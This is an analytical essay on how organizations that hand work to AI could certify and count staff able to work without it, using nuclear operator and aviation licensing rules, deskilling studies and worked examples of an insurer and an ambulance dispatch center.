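Faster reviews could make errors in the safety analysis harder to catch. The NRC says it should be able to issue an operating license under Part 57 within six to 12 months of accepting an application, if the application is complete and construction stays on schedule. Standardized designs should make later reviews easier, since the agency would already have studied the reactor, but a mistake in a standard design would affect every copy. Under the proposal, an outside panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, would review the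 new or unusual features of each combined application for construction and operation. However, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance timeline lists a planned rule to rescind functions of that committee.

These objections matter more for larger reactors. A reactor that produces a few kilowatts contains much less radioactive material than a large power plant, so even a serious mistake in its safety analysis could do only limited harm, and it would make little sense to require the same crew for both. Part 53 deserves more caution because it also covers large reactors. If one of those qualified as self-reliant and the analysis was wrong, the company would have saved money on operators who could have prevented a great deal of harm.

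### A safe plant may still stop working

Most of these regulators require a skilled human because the safety case depends on one. Part 57 separates the two kinds of plant by whether someone must act to keep radiation doses within the limit. EASA requires two pilots at the controls because nobody has shown that one pilot is as safe.

The match isn't perfect. Operator-independent plants would still need licensed operators, partly because the Atomic Energy Act requires a license to work the controls and partly because the NRC wants someone available for unforeseen emergencies. Because people can also cause accidents, Part 57 would apply one of its control-room design requirements wherever operator action is needed or a plausible human error could push doses over the limit. But which of the two kinds of operator license applies depends only on whether operator action is needed.

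None of these requirements is meant to ensure that people could take over the routine work if the automation stopped. Suppose a town in Alaska gets its heat and electricity from an operator-independent microreactor, and the control system fails one night in January. The reactor shuts down and cools itself as designed. Nobody receives a dangerous dose of radiation, so the safety case has held up, but the town has no heat. The operators might not be able to run the reactor by hand until a technician arrived, because Part 57 would only require them to have the skills for their assigned duties, and a company might never assign them manual operation.

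The town could still want people who can take over, or it could keep diesel generators, which might be cheaper. Either way, the town would be deciding how long it can manage without the reactor, and a nuclear safety regulator has no particular reason to decide that for it. The same applies to any organization that wants to be able to take work back from a machine that is safe to switch off.

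## Do the conditions behind these rules hold for work done by AI?

An organization that hands office work to AI could copy much of the system for pilots and reactor operators by listing the tasks, testing people on real cases and giving them practice. But pilots and operators mainly have to show that they can reach a safe state within hours, whereas an organization that loses its AI may have to keep working for weeks with too few people. The evidence that people lose skill by using AI is also thinner than the evidence about pilots.

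Consider again the insurer whose AI settles its claims. A certificate would show that an adjuster could take over only if all of the following were true:

- The insurer can list the tasks that make up the job.
- The tasks stay much the same from one test to the next.
- A realistic test exists.
- Someone independent of the insurer and of the AI can grade it.
- Adjusters can practice on real claims between tests.
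- Someone who passes can do what the insurer would need in an outage.

### Listing and testing the work

An insurance adjuster checks that the policy covers the loss, estimates the damage, looks for signs of fraud and decides what to pay. The insurer could turn this work into a list like the NRC's 27 tasks, with items such as a burst pipe, a stolen car and a disputed injury instead of reactor startups and coolant leaks. The list would miss some of the judgment involved, such as sensing that a claimant's story is implausible, but the lists for pilots have the same weakness.

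The tasks given to AI probably change faster than flying does. Landing a Boeing 737 takes much the same skill as it did two years ago, but an insurer may rewrite its policies every year. Once AI has replaced the people who read claims, the insurer may also stop updating the forms, checklists and price tables they used, so an adjuster who still has the skill may have no current materials to work with. The insurer would have to keep a manual procedure up to date and test people on the current version, much as a nuclear company has to keep its simulator matched to the plant.

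A realistic test is easier to build for claims adjusting than for flying, because adjusters already work at a desk. The insurer can turn off the AI and give the adjuster some files. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, propose a similar test for people who check work with the help of AI. The test would use cases the person has not seen, and could include planted errors in some of them. It would also count false alarms, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error.

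Precise results require many files. An adjuster who catches half of all errors in the long run could score from 40 to 60 on a test with 100 flawed files. With 100 sound files mixed in and 20 minutes for each file, the test would take about 67 hours. Most insurers would have to accept a shorter test with a less precise result, or combine the results of many adjusters to judge the department as a whole.

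The insurer also has to make sure that people take the test without AI. An examiner in a cockpit can see whether the autopilot is on, but Shen and Tamkin (2026) had trouble keeping programmers from using AI while preparing the experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. In the first trial run, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25 percent still did, despite stricter warnings. The researchers then switched to a recruitment service that let them check screen recordings. Staff in a supervised room would have less opportunity to cheat than these online workers, but an unsupervised test on an office laptop would prove very little.

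Grading is harder because, after three years, the insurer's recent files contain the AI's decisions. If the insurer uses those as the answer key, it measures how often the adjuster agrees with the AI, and an adjuster who spots one of the AI's mistakes loses points. Using a second AI to grade may not help, since both could have learned from the same wrong information. People would have to work out the right answers without AI, and the insurer might have to rely on staff whose own skills are fading. It would do better to prepare cases with agreed answers before it hands the work to the AI, though it would have to revise them as its policies changed.

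Airlines and nuclear companies also grade many of their own staff, but a regulator approves their programs or inspects their tests. An insurer that created its own certificates would need an outsider to do the same.

Unlike reactor operators, adjusters can practice on live work without much danger. If the insurer receives 6,000 claims a week and each of its sixty adjusters settles two of them unaided, the adjusters practice on only 2 percent of the claims. The AI can check each decision before any money goes out, which protects the customer and gives the adjuster feedback. But adjusters may take less care if they know the AI will catch their mistakes, so the insurer would still need the test.

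### Weeks of work instead of one landing

A test of a few hours covers most of what pilots and reactor operators must do to reach a safe state, except in rare emergencies like the one at Fukushima Daiichi. After the aircraft lands or the reactor shuts down, the airline can put the passengers on another flight, and the grid can usually draw on other power plants.

When the insurer's AI fails, claims keep arriving. If each adjuster can settle 25 claims a week without AI, sixty adjusters can settle 1,500. With 6,000 new claims a week, the backlog grows by 4,500 a week, and after four weeks 18,000 customers are waiting. The insurer would need 240 adjusters to keep up, so it would be 180 short even if all sixty had passed a perfect test.

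Airlines and nuclear plants mostly avoid this shortage because the law sets a minimum crew. Every airliner carries its own pilots, so an airline that doubles its fleet also has to find more people who can take over. Companies often adopt AI to do more work with fewer people. The better this works, the less a certificate for each remaining person shows about whether the company could manage without the AI.

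A short test of individual skill would miss other problems too. An adjuster who handles ten files accurately in one morning may make many more mistakes in the third week of overtime. Someone also has to sort the incoming claims, answer the phones and decide who gets paid first, which the AI may have been doing. Insurers that rent the same AI system may all lose it on the same day and be unable to borrow adjusters from one another. To find these problems, the insurer could run one region without AI for a week. This would cost far more than testing individuals, but it would be much closer to a real outage.

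A long outage gives people time to relearn. Gan and Gan simulated organizations that use an automatic error checker and minimize the combined cost of practice, training and errors. With the most accurate checker, the organization catches 99.3 percent of errors while the checker works, and its staff stop practicing on routine work. When the checker fails, they catch 21.5 percent at first, compared with 75 percent at an organization that had a much less accurate checker. But the staff start rebuilding their skill at once, and after ten periods the gap is about 6 percentage points. These numbers follow from the model's assumptions and are not measurements, and a "period" could be a week or a year.

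A pilot has to perform well from the first minute, but in a two-month outage, how fast the adjusters relearn may matter as much as how good they are on the first day. New recruits would probably arrive too late to help. Gan and Gan give an example in which an organization loses 10 percent of its capability each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. That organization would have to start with 37 percent more capability than it needs.

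### When it is safe to stop

The best reply is that many functions do have a safe state. The insurer can stop all automatic payments so that it doesn't pay the wrong people while nobody is checking. Gan and Gan accept this point and write that an organization may need few or no people in reserve if it can safely delay its decisions or suspend the service.

The insurer could then certify people for a much smaller job. They would have to halt the payments, find the claims that cannot wait, settle those by hand, and keep good enough records to restart later. If 5 percent of claims are urgent, such as those from families whose homes have burned down, twelve adjusters could handle the resulting 300 a week. This job is much closer to what pilots and reactor operators have to prove they can do, so the same methods should work fairly well.

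Stopping gets less safe as time passes. A homeowner with a damaged roof may be able to wait a week but not a rainy month, so some ordinary claims become urgent. The insurer would have to decide in advance how long it can stay in this state and what it will do after that. It might accept cruder decisions, such as paying all small claims immediately and auditing them later. It could also hold back more of the suspicious claims. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organization that caught 21.5 percent of errors at the start of an outage could catch 50.6 percent if it let its false alarms rise from 5 to 20 percent.

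Other functions can't stop even for an hour. A city that used AI to dispatch ambulances would need people who could immediately take over the full volume of work, so a certificate for stopping safely wouldn't help.

### Did doctors lose skill after using AI?

The best-known evidence that people get worse at a job after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the colon with a camera. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while the AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. Colonoscopy with AI is more like flying than claims handling, because the doctor still performs the whole procedure and can carry on if the AI fails.

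Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 that the doctors did without AI in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true drop could be much smaller or larger than the 6 points observed.

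The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or avoid it, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening program on January 1, 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex and still found a decline, but they did not know why 37 percent of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. The two centers that had found the most adenomas before AI was introduced also had the largest declines. Some of their decline could be regression to the mean, since three unusually good months tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

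With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, which was also a lower rate than before the AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work it had already made worse. But the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

Even if the AI caused the decline, it probably didn't do so by depriving the doctors of practice. They still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, and the number they did without it fell by only 18 percent. Three months is also a short time for people with an average of almost 28 years of experience to lose a skill. The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. A recency rule would do little to prevent this, because these doctors as a group had plenty of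 recent unaided practice.

A newer study found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3 percent of patients before using AI and 27.2 percent afterward. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9 percent of patients before using AI, 39.5 percent while using it, and 36.3 percent afterward, but the lasting gain almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctors had done the colonoscopies.

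This doesn't rule out a real loss among the experienced doctors. Given the study's margin of error, their true rate afterward could have been as low as about 23 percent. Both studies may also be right. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect might be real but temporary. That would fit a lapse of attention better than a lost skill. They also discuss a study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline over three years, though doctors might have improved over that time anyway.

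Reviews of the field have been cautious. *Augmentation or erosion?*, which examines AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence about doctors' skill after they had used AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* calls that study "contested" and notes that an earlier randomized trial found no improvement in detection from this kind of AI.

### People who never learn the task

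The doctors in Poland had decades of experience before they used AI. Someone who uses AI from the start may never acquire the skill, and the experimental evidence for this is stronger than the evidence that experienced people lose skills they already have.

Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar Python library (a package of ready-made code) with or without an AI assistant. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used AI averaged 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the AI group would be at about the 23rd percentile of the other group. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a programmer most needs to check an AI's work. The group without AI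 probably did better on these questions because they ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the AI. The four who had it write all their code averaged 39 percent, while the seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65 percent. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so better programmers may have asked better questions. People took the quiz right after the tasks, so the experiment does not show what they remembered a month later.

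Other experiments, several of them reviewed in Fan's *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), disagree about whether AI helps or harms learning. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high school students, a basic AI tutor lowered later math exam scores by 17 percent, but a version that gave hints instead of solutions did no detectable harm. Barcaui found that students who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. In a study of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, however, access to AI raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding learning across the population.

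An organization would have to treat these two groups differently. Recency rules and refresher training are meant for people who have already earned an initial certificate. An adjuster who joined after the AI took over has no unaided skill to refresh, and two unaided claims a week might keep a veteran in practice but would teach a beginner very slowly. The insurer would have to train new adjusters to do the whole job without AI and test them before it could rely on a recency rule. This training could be the most expensive part of the system, because the insurer would be paying people to learn a job it no longer needs them to do on an ordinary day.

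### Proposals to require practice without AI

Several authors want people who use AI to follow rules like those for pilots and reactor operators. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (2026), by Ong, Merle and colleagues, a group of clinicians and Lufthansa flight-safety staff, proposes such rules for medicine. Hospitals might keep trainees away from AI until they have basic competence. Qualified doctors would do a minimum amount of work without AI, possibly under "manual proficiency quotas," and hospitals would track how well they did. Unannounced breaks from AI would test whether they could manage without it. Britain's screening program for diabetic eye disease already does some of this by regularly testing the people who grade the images.

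Ong and colleagues acknowledge that patients vary more than aircraft do and that aviation has stronger central oversight, so they do not offer aviation as a blueprint. Their quotas would go further than aviation does, since the FAA tells airlines not to set quotas for hand flying without scientific evidence. There is even less evidence about how much unaided practice a doctor needs.

Gan and Gan's proposal is closer to the nuclear rules. People who check work with AI would do a minimum amount of checking without it, take a periodic unaided test, and return under supervision if they fell below the minimum. The organization would base the minimum on how many errors its people must be able to catch, rather than on hours worked. This improves on counting shifts, but the organization would first have to measure how much practice produces how much skill.

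The same model gives a rough idea of the cost. Gan and Gan required their simulated organizations to be able to catch at least half of all errors whenever the checker failed. This raised costs by about 15 percent for the organization with the most accurate checker and did not raise them for the other two, which already kept enough skill. Organizations whose AI works best may therefore resist the requirement most, even though they would otherwise practice least.

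*The enrichment paradox* (2026) argues for a simpler rule, which is to work without AI one day in five. In its simulation, people who did so kept 92 percent more capability than people with no such rule. It cites as a precedent the FAA's alerts on manual flying, which it describes as "effectively implementing a mandatory practice policy" during cruise. This misreads the alerts, because airlines are free to ignore them and pilots have to use the autopilot at normal airliner cruising altitudes. The 92 percent figure also depends on the simulation's assumed rates of learning and forgetting, so it is weak evidence for choosing one day in five over one in ten.

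*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing people while the AI is still running. The organization secretly adds mistakes to the AI's advice and sees whether staff notice, much as companies send fake scam emails to their own employees. This avoids a problem with simulator tests, where people know they are being tested. But it tests whether staff can catch the AI's mistakes, and an adjuster who is good at that might still be far too slow at settling claims without the AI.

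Hunter and colleagues would never run one of their drills on a live system in a setting such as nuclear command, because someone might act on the false advice before the organization could stop them. They also warn that staff might become anxious, stop trusting good advice, or switch to AI tools that their employer does not monitor.

Other writers doubt that people need to keep every skill. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, describe the Polish result as "skill reallocation." If AI reliably spots adenomas, doctors may practice spotting them less and put more effort into viewing the whole colon or deciding what to do about a growth. Van de Sande and colleagues accept this as long as hospitals keep the skills they need when the AI is missing or wrong, and they support scheduled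 practice with the AI off. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much skill to keep.

A stronger objection is that practice without AI can harm the people it is done on. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. If that figure is right, for every 100 colonoscopies doctors did without AI to stay in practice, they would miss adenomas in about eight patients whom AI would have helped. In their reply to the letters, three of the study's authors noted that many observational studies have found no such benefit, so the harm may be much smaller. Doctors could practice on recorded examinations instead, which would put no patient at risk but would not exercise their skill at moving the camera.

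## How could an organization count staff certified to work without AI?

An organization could count a person as able to do a job without AI if that person once qualified for it, has recently done it without AI, and has recently passed a test without AI. Comparing this count with the number of people the job would need gives a rough idea of how well the organization would manage if the AI failed. This measure draws on the FAA's rules for pilots and the NRC's rules for reactor operators, but neither agency uses it.

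### The certified count and the coverage ratio

The certified count is the number of people who, on a given date, hold a current certificate to do a function without AI. Each person must meet all the conditions in the table.

| Condition | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|
| Initially qualified for the whole job | A reactor operator's license or a pilot's rating on an aircraft type |
| Recently practiced without AI | The reactor operator's minimum shifts each quarter, or the pilot's three takeoffs and landings in 90 days |
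| Passed a recent test without AI | The reactor operator's annual operating test, or the pilot's proficiency check |

The coverage ratio is the number of certified staff divided by the number of people needed to run the function without AI. At a ratio of 1, the organization has exactly enough certified staff.

Each person counted must meet every condition. If 30 of 50 employees have practiced and 30 have passed a test, as few as ten may have done both. The organization therefore needs records for each person, not totals for the department. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart F—Licenses* already requires nuclear companies to keep each operator's examinations, answers and test results until the operator renews the license, so someone else can check later whether a pass was justified.

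The organization also has to decide how much practice is enough and how old a test may be. Research on skill decay doesn't supply those numbers, and the FAA's objection to quotas without evidence applies here. The organization could start with a provisional minimum and adjust it as test results come in.

### Fifty dispatchers

Suppose a city uses AI to assess emergency calls and choose which ambulance to send. It employs 50 people who qualified as dispatchers. Without the AI, it would need nine dispatchers on duty at all hours, which takes four crews, or 36 people. If all 50 count, the city has 14 more than it needs.

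Thirty of the fifty have done the required practice without AI, and 27 of those passed their last test. The certified count is therefore 27, nine fewer than the 36 the city needs, and the coverage ratio is 27/36, or 0.75.

Staffing nine positions around the clock takes 1,512 hours of work a week, which is 42 hours each for all 36 dispatchers or 56 hours each for the 27 who are certified. The certified dispatchers could probably work those hours and keep answering calls at all nine positions for a week or two, but they would get tired and make more mistakes.

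Of the 20 dispatchers without recent practice, 14 have a current test pass. If the city copied the NRC's reactivation rule, those 14 could return after 40 hours of supervised work. That would raise the number of certified dispatchers to 41 and the coverage ratio to 41/36, or about 1.14. The average week would fall to about 37 hours. The other nine employees would take longer, because three have practiced but did not pass the test and six have neither recent practice nor a current pass.

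All 14 could return after roughly a week if enough certified colleagues were free to supervise them, but those colleagues would already be working 56-hour weeks. If only seven could supervise at a time, coverage would be 34/36, or 0.94, after the first week and 1.14 after the second. The city could avoid this delay by giving people their 40 hours before anything fails, though they would then have to keep practicing to stay certified.

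### Why the time since the failure matters

The city's coverage is 0.75 or 1.14, depending on how long the AI has been down, so reporting several figures, as in the table, would be more useful than reporting one.

| Time since the AI failed | People able to work without it | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| First minutes | On average 4.9 of the 9 on duty | 0.54 |
| First day, once the others have been called in | 27, with 36 needed | 0.75 |
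| After one or two weeks | 41, with 36 needed | 1.14 |
| After the rest have retrained and passed a test | Up to 50, with 36 needed | Up to 1.39 |

The first row assumes that nine dispatchers are on duty when the AI fails and that the city ignores certificates when it plans shifts. In that case, about one shift in six would have three or fewer certified people. If the city instead spread its 27 certified dispatchers evenly over the four crews, every shift would have six or seven.

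Nuclear plants already plan their emergency staffing this way. An NRC rule requires a plant to have enough people for the initial response "at all times" and to be able to bring in additional staff promptly. The NRC's 2015 draft guidance lists the people a plant needs on shift, within 60 minutes and within 90 minutes.

Which row matters most depends on the work. An ambulance service has to look at how many people it will have in the first few minutes, while an insurer that can suspend payments for a few days can focus more on how many it will have after a week.

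### How the FAA counts air traffic controllers

The FAA publishes a similar ratio for air traffic controllers. According to *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*, the agency had 10,693 fully certified controllers on September 20, 2025, and its staffing target for 2026 is 12,563, which gives a ratio of 0.85. This is a working example of how to count certified people, but it does not measure how many controllers could work without their automated systems.

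The plan's figures also vary widely by facility. The facility that handles approaches around New York had 112 certified controllers and a target of 160, a ratio of 0.70. The tower at Teterboro, New Jersey, had 16 of 28, or 0.57. Reading, Pennsylvania, had 17 and needed only 11. The extra controllers at Reading can't immediately fill in at Teterboro, because controllers who move have to train for the new facility. About 1,000 previously certified controllers were in this training in April 2026. An organization should likewise calculate a ratio for each function and site. It can't tell from a national total, such as the roughly 3,600 active power reactor operators in NRC's *Operator Licensing*, whether a particular plant has enough.

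The FAA's ratio also rose considerably in 2026 because the agency lowered its target. Its two previous plans had forecast a need for 14,633 controllers, according to PolitiFact. The roughly 11,000 certified controllers of April 2026 would have been 75 percent of that old target, but they are 88 percent of the new one.

Much of the reduction may come from a change in one assumption. The FAA multiplies the staff it needs on duty by an "availability factor," which allows for leave, training and other time away from traffic. It cut this factor from 2.14 to 1.87, which by itself would lower the target by about 13 percent. The target fell by 14 percent. The change followed a review ordered by Congress, so it may well be an improvement, but the controllers' union prefers an earlier model that produces a higher staffing target. The city could raise its ratio the same way. If it decided that eight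 dispatchers per crew were enough, coverage would rise from 0.75 to 27/32, or 0.84. To make such changes visible, an organization should publish the two numbers behind the ratio as well as the ratio itself, and let someone outside the department review how many people it says it needs.

The FAA is also adopting a measure that gives trainees partial credit. This is reasonable for controllers because trainees can work alone on the positions they have mastered. It would be less useful for the dispatch center. If each of the 14 lapsed dispatchers counted as half a person, coverage would be 34/36, or 0.94, but on the first day the city would still have only 27 people who could work alone.

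### Drills at hospitals and utilities

Hospitals already prepare to work without their electronic records. ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), a self-assessment guide from the US health department's office for health information technology, recommends training and testing staff on what to do when the records system is down, and holding an unannounced drill at least once a year. The guide's reason is that many organizations probably have employees who don't know how to work with paper records, a concern similar to Bainbridge's.

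A hospital that uses the guide rates how much of each recommendation it has carried out, in five bands from 0 to 100 percent, but it doesn't have to count the people who passed. It could therefore hold its annual drill and give itself a high rating without knowing how many nurses on a given shift can order a drug on paper.

Some evidence suggests that staff at other hospitals feel unprepared for outages. In *End user experiences of an electronic health records platform*, a 2025 survey at a Kenyan hospital system, only 27 percent of respondents thought there were policies and procedures for continuing to treat patients when the records system was down. Surgical nurses interviewed for *When is digital documentation at its best?*, a Swedish study, were unsure how they would document care if the digital systems stopped. These are impressions, and people who feel unsure might manage well in a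 real outage. A drill that recorded who could do the work would be better evidence.

Utilities have received similar advice. In July 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and its international partners published guidance on disconnecting vital control systems from other networks during a cyberattack. Staff then have to do some automated work by hand, possibly for a long time. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has told operators to plan for weeks or months of isolation and to rehearse switching to manual operation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*.

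The Australian guidance starts with a target for the service, such as how many gallons of water a utility must deliver each day to its critical customers. This is a good way to work out how many people an organization needs. The city might decide to handle only life-threatening calls during an outage, and that six dispatchers per crew are enough to do this. It would then need 24 people, and its 27 would give a coverage ratio of 1.13. It would have to test whether six dispatchers are enough and decide what happens to other callers.

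### What can make the count too high

The same person may appear in two counts. Suppose ten of the 27 certified dispatchers are also certified to answer the city's police line, which runs on the same AI. If the AI goes down and those ten go to the police line, the ambulance service has 17 certified dispatchers left and a coverage ratio of 0.47.

Nuclear companies have made this mistake. NRC's *Enhancements to Emergency Preparedness Regulations* (2011) describes a company that had its shift technical advisor, who is supposed to assess an accident, also lead the fire brigade. In a 1995 study, five of the seven companies surveyed used licensed staff to fight fires. During a fire at one plant in 1991, the crew had so much to do that it failed to notify some key emergency staff. The NRC now requires companies to analyze whether people on shift have conflicting duties. One such *On-Shift Staffing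 Analysis* tracks each position's tasks in five-minute steps for 90 minutes after the plant declares an emergency. The city could list the services that would fail together and assign each person to only one of them.

Certified dispatchers must also be able to log in during an outage. ONC warns that a hospital's backup records system may need different login details from the normal one, and recommends a written policy on who is in charge when the main system is down. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists shared services that can stop a supposedly independent system from working, including those that check users' identities and synchronize computers' clocks. The city should test dispatchers on the equipment they would use in an outage. They should have to log in, find an address and send an ambulance without asking for permission that nobody may be available to give. The city should not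 count those who can't do this until it has fixed the problem, even if their skills are excellent.

An easy test can inflate the count without anyone noticing. Suppose only 20 of the 30 dispatchers with recent practice can do the job, and the test fails only three of the other ten. Then 27 people pass, but the city's true coverage is 20/36, or 0.56. The NRC's commissioners asked for emergency exercises that challenge participants and do not "precondition" their responses by teaching them to expect the same events each time. The city could vary its cases and ask an outside examiner to regrade some of the tests. It could also give the test to a few people who have never been dispatchers, since the test is too easy if they pass.

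Records of practice can be misleading too. A dispatcher might choose the ambulance after the AI has ranked the calls by urgency, then log the shift as unaided. The NRC addressed a similar problem in *Clarified Guidance for Licensed Operator Watch-Standing Proficiency* (2007). It had kept finding operators who did not properly maintain their proficiency, so it repeated its 1987 advice on extra crew members and said companies must document the hours.

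The dispatch software could record which AI features were on during each call. The log could show separately whether a person or AI assessed the call, chose the ambulance and planned the route, just as the FAA's list of practice combinations specifies which systems are off. It would not show whether someone asked an AI system on a personal phone, so supervisors would also have to watch some of the practice.

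The city should certify people and calculate coverage separately for each role. Under the 2007 guidance, a senior reactor operator who spends every required shift supervising still counts as active at the controls. If the city did the same, it might count a manager who hasn't taken a call in years as certified to take calls. A shortage in one role can also stop the whole service. If every crew needs a certified supervisor and the city has only two, it can't properly staff four crews, however many dispatchers it has.

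Even if all nine members of a crew are certified, they may never have worked together without AI. They might all wait for someone else to send the ambulance, or send two to the same address. The Australian guidance similarly warns that testing one piece of equipment in isolation may miss its dependence on other systems, so operators should periodically test all their vital systems together. The city could have each crew work a simulated shift without AI, with a realistic number of calls, and report both the number of complete crews that have passed and the number of certified individuals.

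The count also goes out of date as people leave. A certificate to work without AI should end when its holder leaves, as a reactor operator's license does, and the organization should forecast how many certified staff it will lose. The FAA expects to lose 760 of its 10,693 certified controllers in the 2026 fiscal year, or about 7 percent. If the city lost certified dispatchers at that rate and certified nobody new, it would have about 22 after three years, and its coverage would fall from 0.75 to 0.60. This could easily happen at an organization that uses AI to avoid hiring replacements.

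### What it would cost

Training a new person takes much longer than keeping an experienced one in practice. The FAA allows two to three years to train a controller, and many trainees never finish. In 2026 it planned to hire 2,200 trainees and expected to lose 951, most of them at its academy. Before starting license training, a reactor operator candidate typically needs at least six months of experience as an unlicensed operator at the plant, or 12 to 18 months at another one, according to an NRC eligibility form. The training itself takes 18 to 24 months, according to *Reactor Operator*, an undated careers page and a weak source.

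A reactor operator can stay active with 240 hours of shift work a year. If a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year, two to three years of training takes 3,600 to 5,400 paid hours. One person could stay in practice for 15 to 22 years in the same number of hours. The real difference is somewhat smaller, because trainees do some useful work and people in practice also need tests and refresher training. Still, the comparison suggests that an organization should be slow to let its last experienced people go.

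Paying certified staff to stay may be cheaper than replacing them. The FAA spent about $12.3 million on bonuses for almost 400 air traffic controllers and supervisors who were eligible to retire, or roughly $31,000 each. Some might have stayed anyway, so the FAA probably spent more than that for each person the bonuses kept.

For the dispatch center, 240 hours a year for each of 36 people would come to 8,640 hours, or the work of almost five full-time employees. Because the dispatchers would still be answering real calls, the city would lose only the extra time they take without AI, though slower or worse decisions could also cause harm. If an unaided dispatcher handled half as many calls as one with AI, about half of the hours would be lost. The city could avoid the risk to patients by using recorded calls, but then all the practice would be paid time away from normal work.

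The city could save money by keeping some dispatchers in reserve. Keeping all 41 in practice would take 9,840 hours a year. Keeping only 27 in practice and giving the other 14 just the annual test would reduce practice to 6,480 hours, saving the equivalent of nearly two full-time employees. But the city would then depend on 56-hour weeks at the start of an outage. The plan would fail if the 14 lost too much skill to keep passing the test, or needed more than 40 hours to recover it. The city could check this at little expense by bringing two or three of them back each year and testing them again after their supervised hours.
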